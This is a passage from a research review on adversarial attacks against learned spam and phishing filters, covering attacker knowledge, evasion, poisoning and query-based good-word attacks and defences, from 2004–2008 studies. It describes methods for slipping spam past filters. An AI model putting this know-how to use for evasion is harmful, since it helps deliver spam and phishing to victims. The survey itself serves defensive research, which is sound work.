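# Access to realistic training data for attacks on learned spam and phishing filters

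## What a filter learns from and what an attacker needs to know

Spam filters and phishing filters sort harmful messages and web pages from legitimate ones. Spam is unsolicited bulk mail, and specialists call legitimate mail ham. Phishing messages and pages imitate a bank, an employer or another trusted party to obtain passwords or payment details. Both kinds of filter can run on handwritten rules, but large providers also use learned filters. Engineers build these by collecting examples, marking each one as harmful or legitimate, and running a procedure that finds patterns separating the two groups. The marked examples are the filter's training data.

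*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first research on deceiving learned classifiers to 2004, and that research was about spam filtering. An attacker who had the provider's training data could build a copy of the filter and test messages on it until one passed. Providers do not release that data, much of which is private correspondence. Attackers, and the researchers who imitate them, therefore use old public mail, their own inboxes, guesses, or the filter's reactions to messages they send. How well these substitutes work depends on the filter and on what the attacker wants to do to it.

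### From labelled examples to a verdict

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) gives a description that fits most learned filters. The training set is D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, where each x is one message or page and each y is its label, +1 for malicious and −1 for legitimate. Software first turns the raw message into features, which are measurable properties such as whether a given word occurs or how many links the message contains. Training then produces a function g that scores any list of features. The filter lets a message through if its score g(x) is below a threshold of zero, and otherwise treats it as malicious.

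In the simplest case g is a weighted sum, with one weight per feature plus a constant. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the words of a sales pitch add up to a score of +3 and the filter stops the message. If the sender adds four words that each carry a weight of −1, the total falls to −1 and the same pitch reaches the inbox. If the score is just under the threshold, the provider can catch the message again by lowering the threshold slightly. For that reason Biggio and colleagues model an attacker who pushes the score as low as possible. The provider can lower the threshold only so far, because a stricter threshold also stops more ham.

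*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) describes how SpamBayes, a statistical mail filter, scores messages. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it occurred in past spam and in past ham (legitimate mail). It combines the word scores into one score for the message using Fisher's method, a statistical procedure, then applies two thresholds to label the message spam, ham or "unsure".

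A phishing-page detector works the same way but uses different features. Many detectors use the page's address. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that a phisher can freely choose the subdomain and path but has to register the domain name, so some features are harder for the attacker to change than others. Other detectors also use properties of the server or the site's reputation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a commercial product in which several models analyse different aspects of a page's image and uncertain cases go to human analysts.

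The two kinds of filter also differ in where their legitimate examples come from. Most legitimate web pages are open to any visitor, so an outsider can gather pages much like those in a phishing detector's training set, even without knowing which ones the vendor chose. Ham sits in private mailboxes and varies by recipient, and some mail filters learn only from one person's or one company's mail.

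### What the attacker may know

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge with four components, θ = (D, X, f, w): the training data D, the set of features X, the learning method f and the trained parameters w, such as the word weights above. Feedback from the running filter is a further source of knowledge. A hat over a symbol means the attacker has only an estimate or a stand-in. D̂ is surrogate data that the attacker collects in place of the real training set, and ŵ denotes the parameters of a surrogate model that the attacker trains on D̂ to imitate the target.

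| Level of knowledge | Training data | Features | Learning method | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ("white-box") | D | X | f | w |
| Limited, with surrogate data ("gray-box") | D̂ | X | f | ŵ |
| Limited, with a surrogate learner ("gray-box") | D̂ | X | f̂ | ŵ |
| Zero ("black-box") | D̂ | X̂ | f̂ | ŵ |

Every row below the first contains D̂, so an attacker without perfect knowledge needs a substitute for the training data or a way to do without one. Biggio and Roli also caution against taking "zero" literally. Anyone who attacks a spam filter knows that its makers trained it on spam and ham, and has some idea of which changes to a message could affect the outcome. The attacker lacks the exact training sample and encoding.

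Knowing some of the components can make up for not knowing others. Someone who has D, X and f can repeat the training and get something close to w. An attacker who already has w hardly needs D to slip a message past the filter; the definition of perfect knowledge in the evasion paper by Biggio and colleagues covers the features, the type of classifier and the trained model, but not the training set. Keeping the training set secret therefore protects a filter much less once the attacker has the trained model.

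Studies define "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" differently. Rosenberg and colleagues classify an attack that uses the filter's numerical score as gray-box, while NIST classifies it as black-box. NIST's white-box attacker knows the training data, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues grade access to the training set separately, as none, read, add or modify. Newer frameworks make finer distinctions. *SoK* (2026), a systematisation of attackers who collude at different stages of a machine-learning pipeline, grades contact with the model as no queries, one query, a fixed number or an unlimited number. *FRAME* (2025), a scheme for scoring risk, has one item for how easily an attacker can obtain actual training samples and another for whether the attacker could get actual data or only similar data. The difference between actual and similar data matters a great deal for mail, because similar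 mail is publicly available but the provider's own mail is not.

### Evasion, poisoning and transfer

An evasion attack changes the message without altering the filter. In the notation of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker starts from a harmful message x₀ and looks for the version x with the lowest estimated score ĝ(x), subject to a limit on how much x may differ from x₀. For spam, the limit might be a maximum number of changed words, so that the message still conveys its sales pitch.

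In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants examples in the filter's training data so that the filter later passes harmful mail or, as sabotage, blocks legitimate mail. Rosenberg and colleagues' grades of access imply that a poisoner needs permission to add to the training set or modify it. Permission to read the set is separate, but it helps the attacker choose better examples to plant.

An attacker who cannot compute the target filter's score can instead train a surrogate model, design a message that defeats it, and send that message to the real filter. This is called transfer, and it often works. NIST reports that models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping decision boundaries, and it names the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as two influences on success. Rosenberg and colleagues say the reasons for transfer are unknown, but they cite a proposal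 that the weakness is a property of the dataset more than of the type of model. If that is right, an attacker who closely matches the target's training data but not its learning method should do better than one who matches the method but not the data.

The other route is query access, in which the attacker submits messages or pages to the target and observes the response. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, if a logistic regression model (a common weighted-sum model) returns its confidence score, an attacker can recover its n weights from n suitable queries by solving equations. A yes-or-no response gives far less information, so the attacker has to find the decision boundary by trial and error. According to NIST, recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Much of the research behind that figure concerns images, where small continuous changes are possible, so it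 applies only loosely to mail.

*Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) describes the most realistic threat to deployed phishing filters as an attacker who can reword a message but cannot look inside the model. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) likewise say that black-box attacks are often the most feasible. Both judgements concern access to the model, and an attacker without that access still needs a source of realistic mail.

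### Why ham is the scarce half

Spammers have plenty of spam, since they write it and can collect other people's from any neglected mailbox. But a filter scores a message by comparing how often its words occur in spam and in legitimate mail (ham). In a filter of the SpamBayes type, a word that occurs in 2% of spam counts as evidence of spam if it occurs in 0.1% of ham, but as evidence of ham if it occurs in 10%. An attacker who has only spam can't tell which is the case, however much of it they collect. The words most useful for evasion are common in the target's ham and rare in spam, and this attacker can only find out which words are rare in spam.

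The work of Biggio and colleagues supplies a second reason. Their method lowers the estimated score step by step, and they found that it can wander into regions of the feature space where neither spam nor ham occurs. A filter's behaviour in such regions is close to arbitrary, because no training example lay there to pin it down. The surrogate may give a reassuringly low score to a strange message that the real filter stops. Their remedy is an extra term in the objective:

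F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) · Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over the n legitimate samples xᵢ that the attacker possesses. The function k is large when x is close to a sample, h sets how close x must be, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. Minimising F moves the attack towards regions where real legitimate mail is dense and the surrogate's estimate is more trustworthy, but this takes more changes to the original message. Without legitimate samples the term is empty, and the attacker again has to trust the surrogate where it is least reliable.

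Biggio and colleagues do not present this as an asymmetry between spam and ham, and they tested the method on malicious PDF files, not on mail. Extending the result to mail is an inference, though a small one. It fits Biggio and Roli's description of spammers who add words typical of legitimate mail by guessing them at random from a reference vocabulary, as one would expect of people who have no ham to consult.

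Attackers can still get some realistic data. Every attacker receives some ordinary mail, though an accountant's inbox is a poor guide to the words that mark legitimate mail in a hospital. Phishers who imitate a large company's notices can get more relevant examples than pill sellers can, because the company sends genuine notices to anyone who opens an account. The shortage mostly disappears for phishing web pages, since an attacker can copy the genuine page.

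### A mailbox behind the target filter

An attacker can also open an account with the provider that runs the target filter, send messages to it and see where they land. A message that reaches the inbox has f(x) = −1, and one that goes to the spam folder has f(x) = +1. This is the simplest form of query access, and it partly makes up for missing data because the target filter itself supplies the labels. Where such labels are available, Biggio and colleagues recommend training the surrogate on them rather than on the true labels, since the aim is to copy the filter, including its mistakes.

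The account supplies labels, but the attacker still needs messages to send. If these look nothing like real ham, the attacker learns little from the verdicts about the part of the feature space that matters. Each message also yields only one of two answers. Sending many near-identical tests can attract attention, and Rosenberg and colleagues point out that many queries from one computer can arouse suspicion and lead a service to stop answering. The verdict may depend on the sender's reputation as well as the text, so a message from a new test address may be classified differently from the same message sent by a spam network. Where the provider adapts its filter to each user, verdicts in the attacker's new, empty mailbox may also differ from those in the victim's. The method should work best against one large filter that treats millions of users alike, and worst against a filter trained on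 a single office's mail.

### What makes a sample realistic

Biggio and colleagues assume that surrogate data come from "the same underlying distribution" as the training data. In practice the match is never exact. A realistic sample has four properties that one can check for any source of mail or pages. It is recent, comes from the right population, is correctly labeled and is complete.

The age of training data matters because spammers and filters both keep changing. Biggio and Roli recount that spammers began to hide their text in images in 2005, sent such images in great volume in 2006 and 2007, and largely dropped the trick after filters caught up. A surrogate trained on mail from those two years would learn to look for a kind of spam that has since become much rarer. Researchers still often have to use old mail. In 2025, Hotoğlu and colleagues tested their attacks on three public mail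 collections, the newest from 2007.

Population means language, country, trade and the habits of particular recipients. Mail from strangers lacks this property more often than the other three. It matters more for ham than for spam, because spammers send much the same messages to everyone.

A label can be wrong because someone marked a newsletter as spam to get rid of it, or because a collector assumed that everything in a certain folder was ham. A correct label can also mean something different to an attacker than to a researcher, because the attacker wants the label that the target filter would give.

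A complete email sample includes the headers, which record the sending servers and the route, and the links, which show where a click would lead. Curators of public collections may strip or alter both to protect privacy, and after some years the linked pages are gone. If the target filter takes features from headers or links, nobody can tell from a sample without them how the filter would score the original message, however natural the text. A web page sample is similarly incomplete if it has only a screenshot or only an address.

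### How published attacks and working systems compare

In a 2021 survey, Rosenberg and colleagues gave each published attack on security classifiers a plus or a minus on five questions. An attack has "reasonable attacker knowledge" if it is gray-box or black-box, it is "end-to-end" if it produces a working message or address rather than only a list of feature values, and it is "effective" if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. The other two questions are whether the dataset represents current threats and whether the features resemble those in real products. Their tables contain seven entries for spam filters and five for classifiers of web addresses, but two of those five concern the throwaway domain names that malicious software generates, not phishing. The survey covers work up to about 2020, so it predates most research on mail written by language models.

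| Plus marks from Rosenberg and colleagues | Spam filters (7 entries) | Web addresses (5 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable attacker knowledge | 5 | 5 |
| End-to-end attack | 5 | 4 |
| Effective | 7 | 5 |
| Representative dataset | 7 | 3 |
| Representative features | 7 | 1 |

The marks in the spam column make the studies look realistic, but the criteria for data are lenient. The dataset question is about "the relevant threats in the wild", which for mail means the spam, so a study can earn its plus with up-to-date spam and ham from any source. Any gray-box attack passes the knowledge question, even one whose surrogate data no real spammer could have assembled. The tables also list the training-time attacks on SpamBayes as plain gray-box, which by the survey's convention implies no access to the training set, although the same survey states that poisoning requires permission to add to it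 or modify it. This is probably because a mail user's filter may train on whatever arrives, so anyone with the address can contribute training data.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked AI practitioners what outsiders can access in their systems. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners responded, of whom 201 completed the whole questionnaire. Outsiders could not access the training data in 71.6% of cases, and the data were public in 6.6%. The model itself was inaccessible in 75.5% of cases and public in 7.7%. Of the respondents, 39.5% said that third parties could query their model and 48.1% said that they could not, while 49.1% made the outputs freely available. In the most common combination (32.8%), outsiders could query the model and see its outputs but could not access the model itself or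 its training data. The second most common (25.1%) was no outside access to any of these.

About 36% of respondents allowed no queries, 15.6% allowed fewer than 100, and roughly as many set no limit. Only 4.8% reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, the range needed for the attacks in most of the evasion papers that Grosse and colleagues compared. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, a share that few respondents thought an outsider could influence. Grosse and colleagues conclude that academic threat models are often too generous to the attacker, though every type of attack they examined was possible somewhere in the sample.

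These figures describe AI systems in general. Only 13.7% of the respondents' companies worked in cybersecurity, most were in Europe or North America, and respondents could report only the access they knew about. Unlike the average system, a mail filter has to accept messages from strangers, which helps the attacker because the filter's owner can hide the results but cannot block the queries. The closest match in the survey is the 7.4% whose systems let outsiders submit inputs but not see the results. A spammer without a test account is in this position, and Grosse and colleagues note that such an attacker depends on transfer. They ask for more research on transfer between datasets as well as between models.

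The practitioner figures are now three years old, and newer work does not replace them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference, and found that those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. Its hypotheses concern awareness, training and company policy, not what an outsider can obtain.

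## Guessing which words look legitimate: the attacks of 2004 and 2005

Many early learned filters judged mail mainly by its words and learned from one person's inbox. Paul Graham, a programmer whose 2002 essay had made these filters popular, thought spammers could get past them only by either adding words that count as innocent or using fewer that count as incriminating (Graham, 2003, *So Far, So Good*). He doubted that adding words would work. He argued that the most useful words are those unusually frequent in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as the names of friends and terms from work, and that a spammer cannot find out what they are (recounted in Graham-Cumming, 2006, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*). Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, claimed that adding legitimate words did get spam through. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a filter called POPFile, remarked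 that opinions seemed to depend on what each company sold.

Several experiments in 2004 and 2005 tested the claim. The simulated attackers had a dictionary, lists of everyday English, a collection of real spam, or the filter's responses to test messages, but none had the filter's training data.

### How a naive Bayes filter adds up evidence

Most of the filters in these experiments used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. To score a new message X, the filter combines each word's frequencies in past spam and past ham as if words occurred independently of one another. That assumption is false, since some words tend to appear together, but it keeps the calculation simple. In logarithms the score is a sum:

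log [P(spam | X) / P(ham | X)] = log [P(spam) / P(ham)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | ham)]

The term before the sum reflects how much of incoming mail is spam. Each term inside the sum corresponds to one word and is positive if the word is more frequent in spam, negative if it is more frequent in ham, and zero if it is equally frequent in both.

Suppose a sales message scores 8 points above the filter's threshold, and the sender may add words but not remove any. The figures below are invented. They are calculated with natural logarithms, using only the words present in the message.

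| Kind of word added | Share of spam containing it | Share of ham containing it | Change in score per word | Words needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A, drawn at random from a dictionary | 0.02% | 0.01% | +0.69 | No number is enough |
| Word B, common in everyday English | 8% | 10% | −0.22 | 36 |
| Word C, typical of ham | 0.1% | 2% | −3.00 | 3 |

Anyone can find words like B in a published frequency list, but they have little effect on the filter because spammers use common English words too. Three words like C have the same effect as 36 like B. If the filter records only whether a word occurs, repeating one C three times has no more effect than using it once, so the sender needs three different ones.

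### Words from a dictionary and from everyday English

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu compared the effect of adding dictionary words to spam with that of adding common English words. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. CRM114 learned only from the messages it had misclassified, as its documentation recommended. Wittel and Wu then took one very short spam message that both filters caught and added between 10 and 400 words to it, making 1,000 versions at each length. They had removed words that suggested spam from the list of common words.

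CRM114 caught every version. The common words even raised its median spam score, possibly because they formed sequences that it had learned to associate with spam. SpamBayes did much worse:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
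| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

An attacker needed to add about 100 common words to get a ham verdict from SpamBayes. Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 were enough to beat the filter, which is true only if an "unsure" verdict counts as getting past it. Wittel and Wu repeated the test after adding the original short message to the training data. With 100 common words, 735 versions still passed as ham, and with 200 all of them did.

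The attacker in this experiment had only a word list and no mail, but still beat one of the two filters. The evidence is thin. All the versions came from a single message, and Wittel and Wu themselves asked for a larger test. Graham-Cumming also reports the criticism that the test messages had very little header information, which most filters of this kind use heavily.

The success of dictionary words also contradicted Graham-Cumming's result. He had reported at a 2004 conference that when he added random words to a short spam message, POPFile delivered only 0.04% of the altered copies. Wittel and Wu suggested that the filters had been trained on different mail or scored messages differently.

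### Real spam combined with stand-ins for ham

In 2005, Lowd and Meek ran a much larger experiment in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, using mail from Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service. Hotmail users had volunteered to label some of their messages as spam or legitimate. Lowd and Meek trained filters on 500,000 of these messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 sent to different users in the first week of May. Each volunteer had labelled too few messages for a personal filter, so all users shared the same one.

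They built two filters from this mail, one using naive Bayes and one using maximum entropy. Maximum entropy, better known today as logistic regression, sets the word weights to separate the two classes as well as possible. Both filters used almost 290,000 features, including words from the subject and body and some header properties. At the same rate of false alarms, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

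Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message lay exactly 1 point above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through. They used the typical weight of the words each attack supplied to calculate how many words it would need, and did not alter any messages at this stage. The filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail at this threshold, a high rate that Lowd and Meek put down partly to labelling errors. The filters were more vulnerable in a brief trial at 5%, so a provider that blocks less legitimate mail might be easier to attack than these results suggest.

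Lowd and Meek assumed that an average attacker would struggle to obtain legitimate mail, so they used stand-ins for it. These were Reuters news articles from 1987, word frequencies for written and spoken British English, and 1992 word frequencies from USENET, an early network of discussion groups. They also used real spam from a public archive for April 2004, just before the filters' training data ended. The "frequent word" attack used only the stand-ins. The "frequency ratio" attack ranked words by how much more often they occurred in a stand-in than in the real spam.

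| Attack | Stand-in for ham | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | None | Counterproductive | Counterproductive |
| Frequent words | Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| | Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| | Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| | USENET | 898 | 845 |
| Frequency ratio | Reuters | 112 | 735 |
| | Written English | 133 | 305 |
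| | Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| | USENET | 257 | 149 |

Random words made a message look more like spam. Lowd and Meek give two reasons, following Graham-Cumming: spam had become the majority of email, and much of it already contained random words. The second reason seems to matter more, because the formula for a word's weight compares the share of spam containing the word with the share of ham containing it, so the volume of spam largely cancels out. An obscure word gets a positive weight if hardly anyone uses it in ordinary mail but spammers had already pasted it in from a dictionary before anyone measured the attack.

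Knowing which words occur in spam cut the number of words an attacker needed against naive Bayes from 1,350 to 112 when Reuters articles stood in for ham, although the articles were 17 years old and were not mail. The attack worked because the ratio of a word's frequency in the articles to its frequency in spam is close to what naive Bayes computes in training. An attacker who ranks words by this ratio has in effect trained a surrogate model on the right spam, but with news articles in place of legitimate mail.

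According to the paper's abstract, adding 150 words or fewer gets half of the blocked spam past either filter. That result requires choosing the best word list for each filter, and the Reuters list that did best against naive Bayes did worst against maximum entropy. An attacker who did not know which filter was running would have done better with the spoken English list, which needed at most 256 words against either.

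These results are consistent with Graham's argument about personal vocabularies. Hotmail's users shared one filter, so its ham words were typical of mail in general, and an attacker could approximate them with news articles. But an attacker would not find the names of a particular person's friends in Reuters or USENET text.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, had proposed a defence based on the same difference. Their attack poisoned the filter by planting common words in spam, which led it to block legitimate mail. To counter this, they suggested giving each word a "trustworthiness", defined by how likely a stranger is to guess whether a given user's vocabulary includes it. The filter would move the spam probability of easily guessed words towards 0.5, where a word contributes nothing to the log-odds. Familiar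 names and words related to specialist interests would keep their full weight.

Stern and colleagues did not test this. They considered ignoring all common words, but warned that some messages would then have no usable words left in the body. The gentler version probably has a similar drawback, since common words carry some evidence. It also suits a personal filter better than one shared by millions of people, who have no single vocabulary to protect.

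### Feedback in place of data

Attackers can also find good words by tracking which messages get delivered, as Graham-Cumming demonstrated at the same 2004 conference. A BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) says he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words each time. The messages contained a web bug, a remote image that loads from the sender's server when the recipient opens the mail. When a message got through, he used its added words to train a second, "evil" filter. This filter eventually identified a small set of words that could get spam past the original filter.

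The words the experiment found were personal, of the kind that Graham had said spammers could not know, and finding them took 10,000 messages to one inbox. Contributors to the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker* discussed why "Berkshire" and "Marriott" should count as innocent, and one guessed that Graham-Cumming had been to a conference there. Stern and colleagues called the method highly impractical for spammers with millions of addresses, and put the total in the trillions of messages. Even for one million people, 10,000 messages each comes to ten billion. Wittel and Wu agreed that the method made no sense against a single user but thought it might be worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter.

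In *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) quotes Skip Montanaro's suggestion that an attacker could have found personal words without the 10,000 messages, by taking them from the target's public web pages and mailing-list posts. Nobody in the exchange reported testing this. It would work only against people who write in public, and the attacker would still have to tailor the words to each recipient.

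Graham-Cumming proposed blocking remote images to cut off the attacker's feedback. Atwood noted in *POPFile vs. POPFile* that, after Microsoft's second service pack for Windows XP, Outlook Express no longer loaded images automatically from senders outside the user's address book. In his 2006 article, Graham-Cumming also recommended suppressing non-delivery reports and error messages from mail servers, and said that preventing all feedback "defeats an active attack trivially". That is true for a filter on somebody's own computer, but an attacker can still get feedback from a webmail service by opening a test account. Some products have also leaked scores to outsiders, as Proofpoint's did in message headers.

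### How many queries replace the missing ham

Lowd and Meek simulated an attacker with such an account. The attacker starts with one spam message and one legitimate message and mixes their words until two versions differ by a single word and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The attacker then tests words one at a time near the threshold, where a single word can change the filter's decision, to find out which ones help. Testing them on an ordinary spam message would reveal little, because a message far above the threshold stays blocked whichever word is added.

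A quick version of the attack stops when it has found a set number of helpful words. A thorough version then compares them and keeps the strongest. Lowd and Meek ran each version 100 times per filter with a vocabulary of 23,000 dictionary words.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed (queries) | Maximum entropy: words needed (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack without feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
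| Quick search with feedback | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Thorough search with feedback | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The two filters had been roughly equal at best without feedback, but an attacker with feedback could beat the more accurate maximum entropy filter much more easily, because it relies on a few very strong weights. Its strongest ham word supplied 63% of the shift that the median blocked message needed, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a setting that keeps weights small. The attacker then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

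Whether this many queries is practical depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for finding a word list that gets 10 million messages delivered, but thought even 10,000 may be too many against a filter with 1,000 accounts. They also considered making the filter's answers deliberately unreliable, but concluded that an attacker could average out the noise by sending more test messages, while the provider's own users would suffer from the added errors.

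In a companion paper, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked a narrower question: how close can an attacker get to the smallest change that lets one particular message through? They write the attacker's cost as

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵃ is the message the spammer would most like to send, x is a disguised version, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. If every aᵢ is 1 and each feature records whether a word is present, a(x) is the number of words added, removed or disguised. The optimum is the lowest cost of any message that the filter passes.

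For a filter that adds up word weights, they proved that an attacker can always find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes to the desired spam, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker starts with a legitimate message that passes and turns it back into the spam step by step. Each step undoes one change, or replaces two changes with one, provided the message still passes. Suppose no such step is left, yet some passing message has fewer than half as many changes. The changes in that message must lower the spam score more on average, and at least one must lower it by more than the attacker's two weakest changes combined. The attacker could then replace those two with that one, which contradicts the assumption that no step was left.

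Lowd and Meek tested the method on the same two Hotmail filters, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and vocabulary. The table shows medians.

| Vocabulary | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to optimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 English words most common in the training mail | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
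| | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random English words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

Every run that found a starting pair ended within 1.5 times the optimum, well inside the guarantee. But 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy never found one, and the medians exclude them. Lowd and Meek thought a different pair of messages would usually solve this. Some successful runs also needed a very large number of queries, up to almost 6.5 million against naive Bayes.

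The results for the two short vocabularies are the most relevant to data access. An outsider could not have compiled the list of words most common in Hotmail's training mail, but a list of 1,000 random English words worked about as well. Random words fail when the attacker adds them without testing, but they are good candidates to test against the filter. With enough queries, the only realistic mail the attacker needs is one legitimate message that the filter accepts.

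### Retraining, and judging a message in parts

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They split their 10,000 test messages in half and disguised the spam in one half with words drawn from lists of 1,000 that the query attacks had found. They then added these messages, correctly labelled, to the training data, with extra copies to give them more weight. Before retraining, attacks using words from the quick search cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by 99.8% for maximum entropy. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much of the disguised spam as they had of the unaltered spam, and they did no worse on ordinary spam.

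The test favoured the defence because the attacker kept using the same word list after the filter had learned it, and somebody had correctly labelled 5,000 recent messages. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is quicker than finding a new list. An attacker with a test account can look for new words as soon as the old ones stop working, so retraining makes the attack harder but doesn't end it.

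Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, wanted a filter that would resist added words before it had seen any. They divided each message into parts and called the message spam if at least one part was spam. The probability that a message is legitimate is then the product of the probabilities for its parts:

P(ham | message) = Π P(ham | partⱼ)

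A single part that is almost certainly spam brings the product close to zero, and innocent words in other parts cannot raise it. An ordinary filter adds all the weights into one sum, so innocent words anywhere in the message can offset the spam.

The way the filter divides the message was decisive. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four methods on 36,674 messages from a public collection released in 2006, sorted by date so that each filter learned from one period and was tested on the next. They added words to half of the spam, using a list of 1,000 words typical of ham that they had compiled from the whole collection. This attacker therefore had much better data than the one with the Reuters articles. They held precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) at 0.9 and measured recall (the share of spam caught).

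| Filter | Recall, no added words | Recall, 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Message cut into upper and lower halves | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Words sorted into spam-like, neutral and ham-like groups | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Half of the spam was unaltered, so a recall of 0.500 means that naive Bayes missed about as many messages as the researchers had disguised. Sorting the words into groups almost cancelled the attack, because the added words all ended up in the ham-like group and left the spam-like group unchanged. Cutting the message in half worked less well, and scattering the added words through the text reduced its recall further, to 0.506. The attack succeeded against the ordinary filters even though only about 10% of the added words were among the 500 features that the filters used.

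Jorgensen and colleagues also gave the attacker the actual training mail and the list of features, and put every useful ham word into every spam message. Recall fell to 0.055 for naive Bayes and 0.057 for logistic regression. The filter that sorted words into groups kept a recall of 0.743, but its precision fell to 0.772. The researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. This attack was also stronger because it altered all of the spam and used the whole list, so the difference does not measure the value of the training data alone.

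Jorgensen and colleagues confirmed that retraining helps. Adding ten words typical of legitimate email to half of the training spam made most of the filters far more resistant. They stress that this works only if later attacks use the same words, which nobody can guarantee.

### Replacing words, and filters that use other evidence

All these attacks add words. Graham's other option was to use fewer incriminating words. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues automated this in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), with a program that replaced words that looked like spam with synonyms that did not. To identify the words to replace, they trained a copy of the SpamAssassin filter on about 18,000 spam and 12,000 ham messages from public archives. The approach assumes that other people's filters have learned similar weights. They supported this assumption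 by finding that, on average, about 80% of the 100 most frequent terms in one month's spam were also among the top 100 in another month of 2006.

They tried 100 recent spam messages on three filters, after removing all headers except the subject line. The most aggressive version of the attack, which also disguised some letters, raised the number of messages that got through from 25 to 56 on DSPAM, from 25 to 32 on SpamAssassin and from 15 to 23 on Gmail. DSPAM relied mostly on word statistics, while SpamAssassin also used other kinds of evidence. The attack did mislead the part of SpamAssassin that analyzed words, and the share of messages given that part's highest spam score fell from 30% to 2%. But many of the messages linked to web addresses on a block list, and one such link could add more than 10 points to a message's total score, when 5 were enough to stop it.

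The Gmail result is the only one here from a large provider's working filter. A surrogate built from public mail did transfer to it, but the gain was 8 messages in 100, and the substitutions made the messages harder to read. The program sometimes replaced "go" with "locomote", and it found no synonym for about a quarter of the words it tried to replace.

The word counts from these experiments are therefore weak evidence about a present-day provider's filter. The experiments tested filters that added up the weights of separate words, and most of the mail dates from 2004 to 2007. If a filter also uses the sender's reputation, the links and the order of the words, adding or replacing words is at most one part of an attack, as Karlberger and colleagues said of SpamAssassin.

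The reasoning about feedback carries over better, because it depends on whether the attacker can see the filter's verdicts, not on how the filter was trained. The guarantee of coming within twice the optimum does not carry over, because its proof requires a filter that sums fixed weights. The proof also assumes that the filter stays the same during the search and tolerates thousands of near-identical messages from one source.

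In 2005 Lowd and Meek rejected detecting these attacks by looking for lists of unrelated words, because a spammer could hide the list in plausible text, perhaps by using a language model to build sentences around the chosen words. Language models now do this routinely, which makes hiding the words easier, but the spammer still has to know which words to use.

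## Knowing one recipient's mail: the SpamBayes experiments and stolen mailboxes

An attacker can also put words typical of legitimate mail into spam, so that a filter trained on that spam blocks legitimate mail. Stern and colleagues described this kind of poisoning in 2004. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) measured how much it damages SpamBayes and how much an attacker gains by knowing what mail the victim expects.

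They considered two kinds of attacker. A spammer wants the filter to make so many mistakes that the victim turns it off and sees every advertisement. A company competing for a contract wants to stop one message, a rival's bid, from reaching the client.

### How SpamBayes learns from incoming mail

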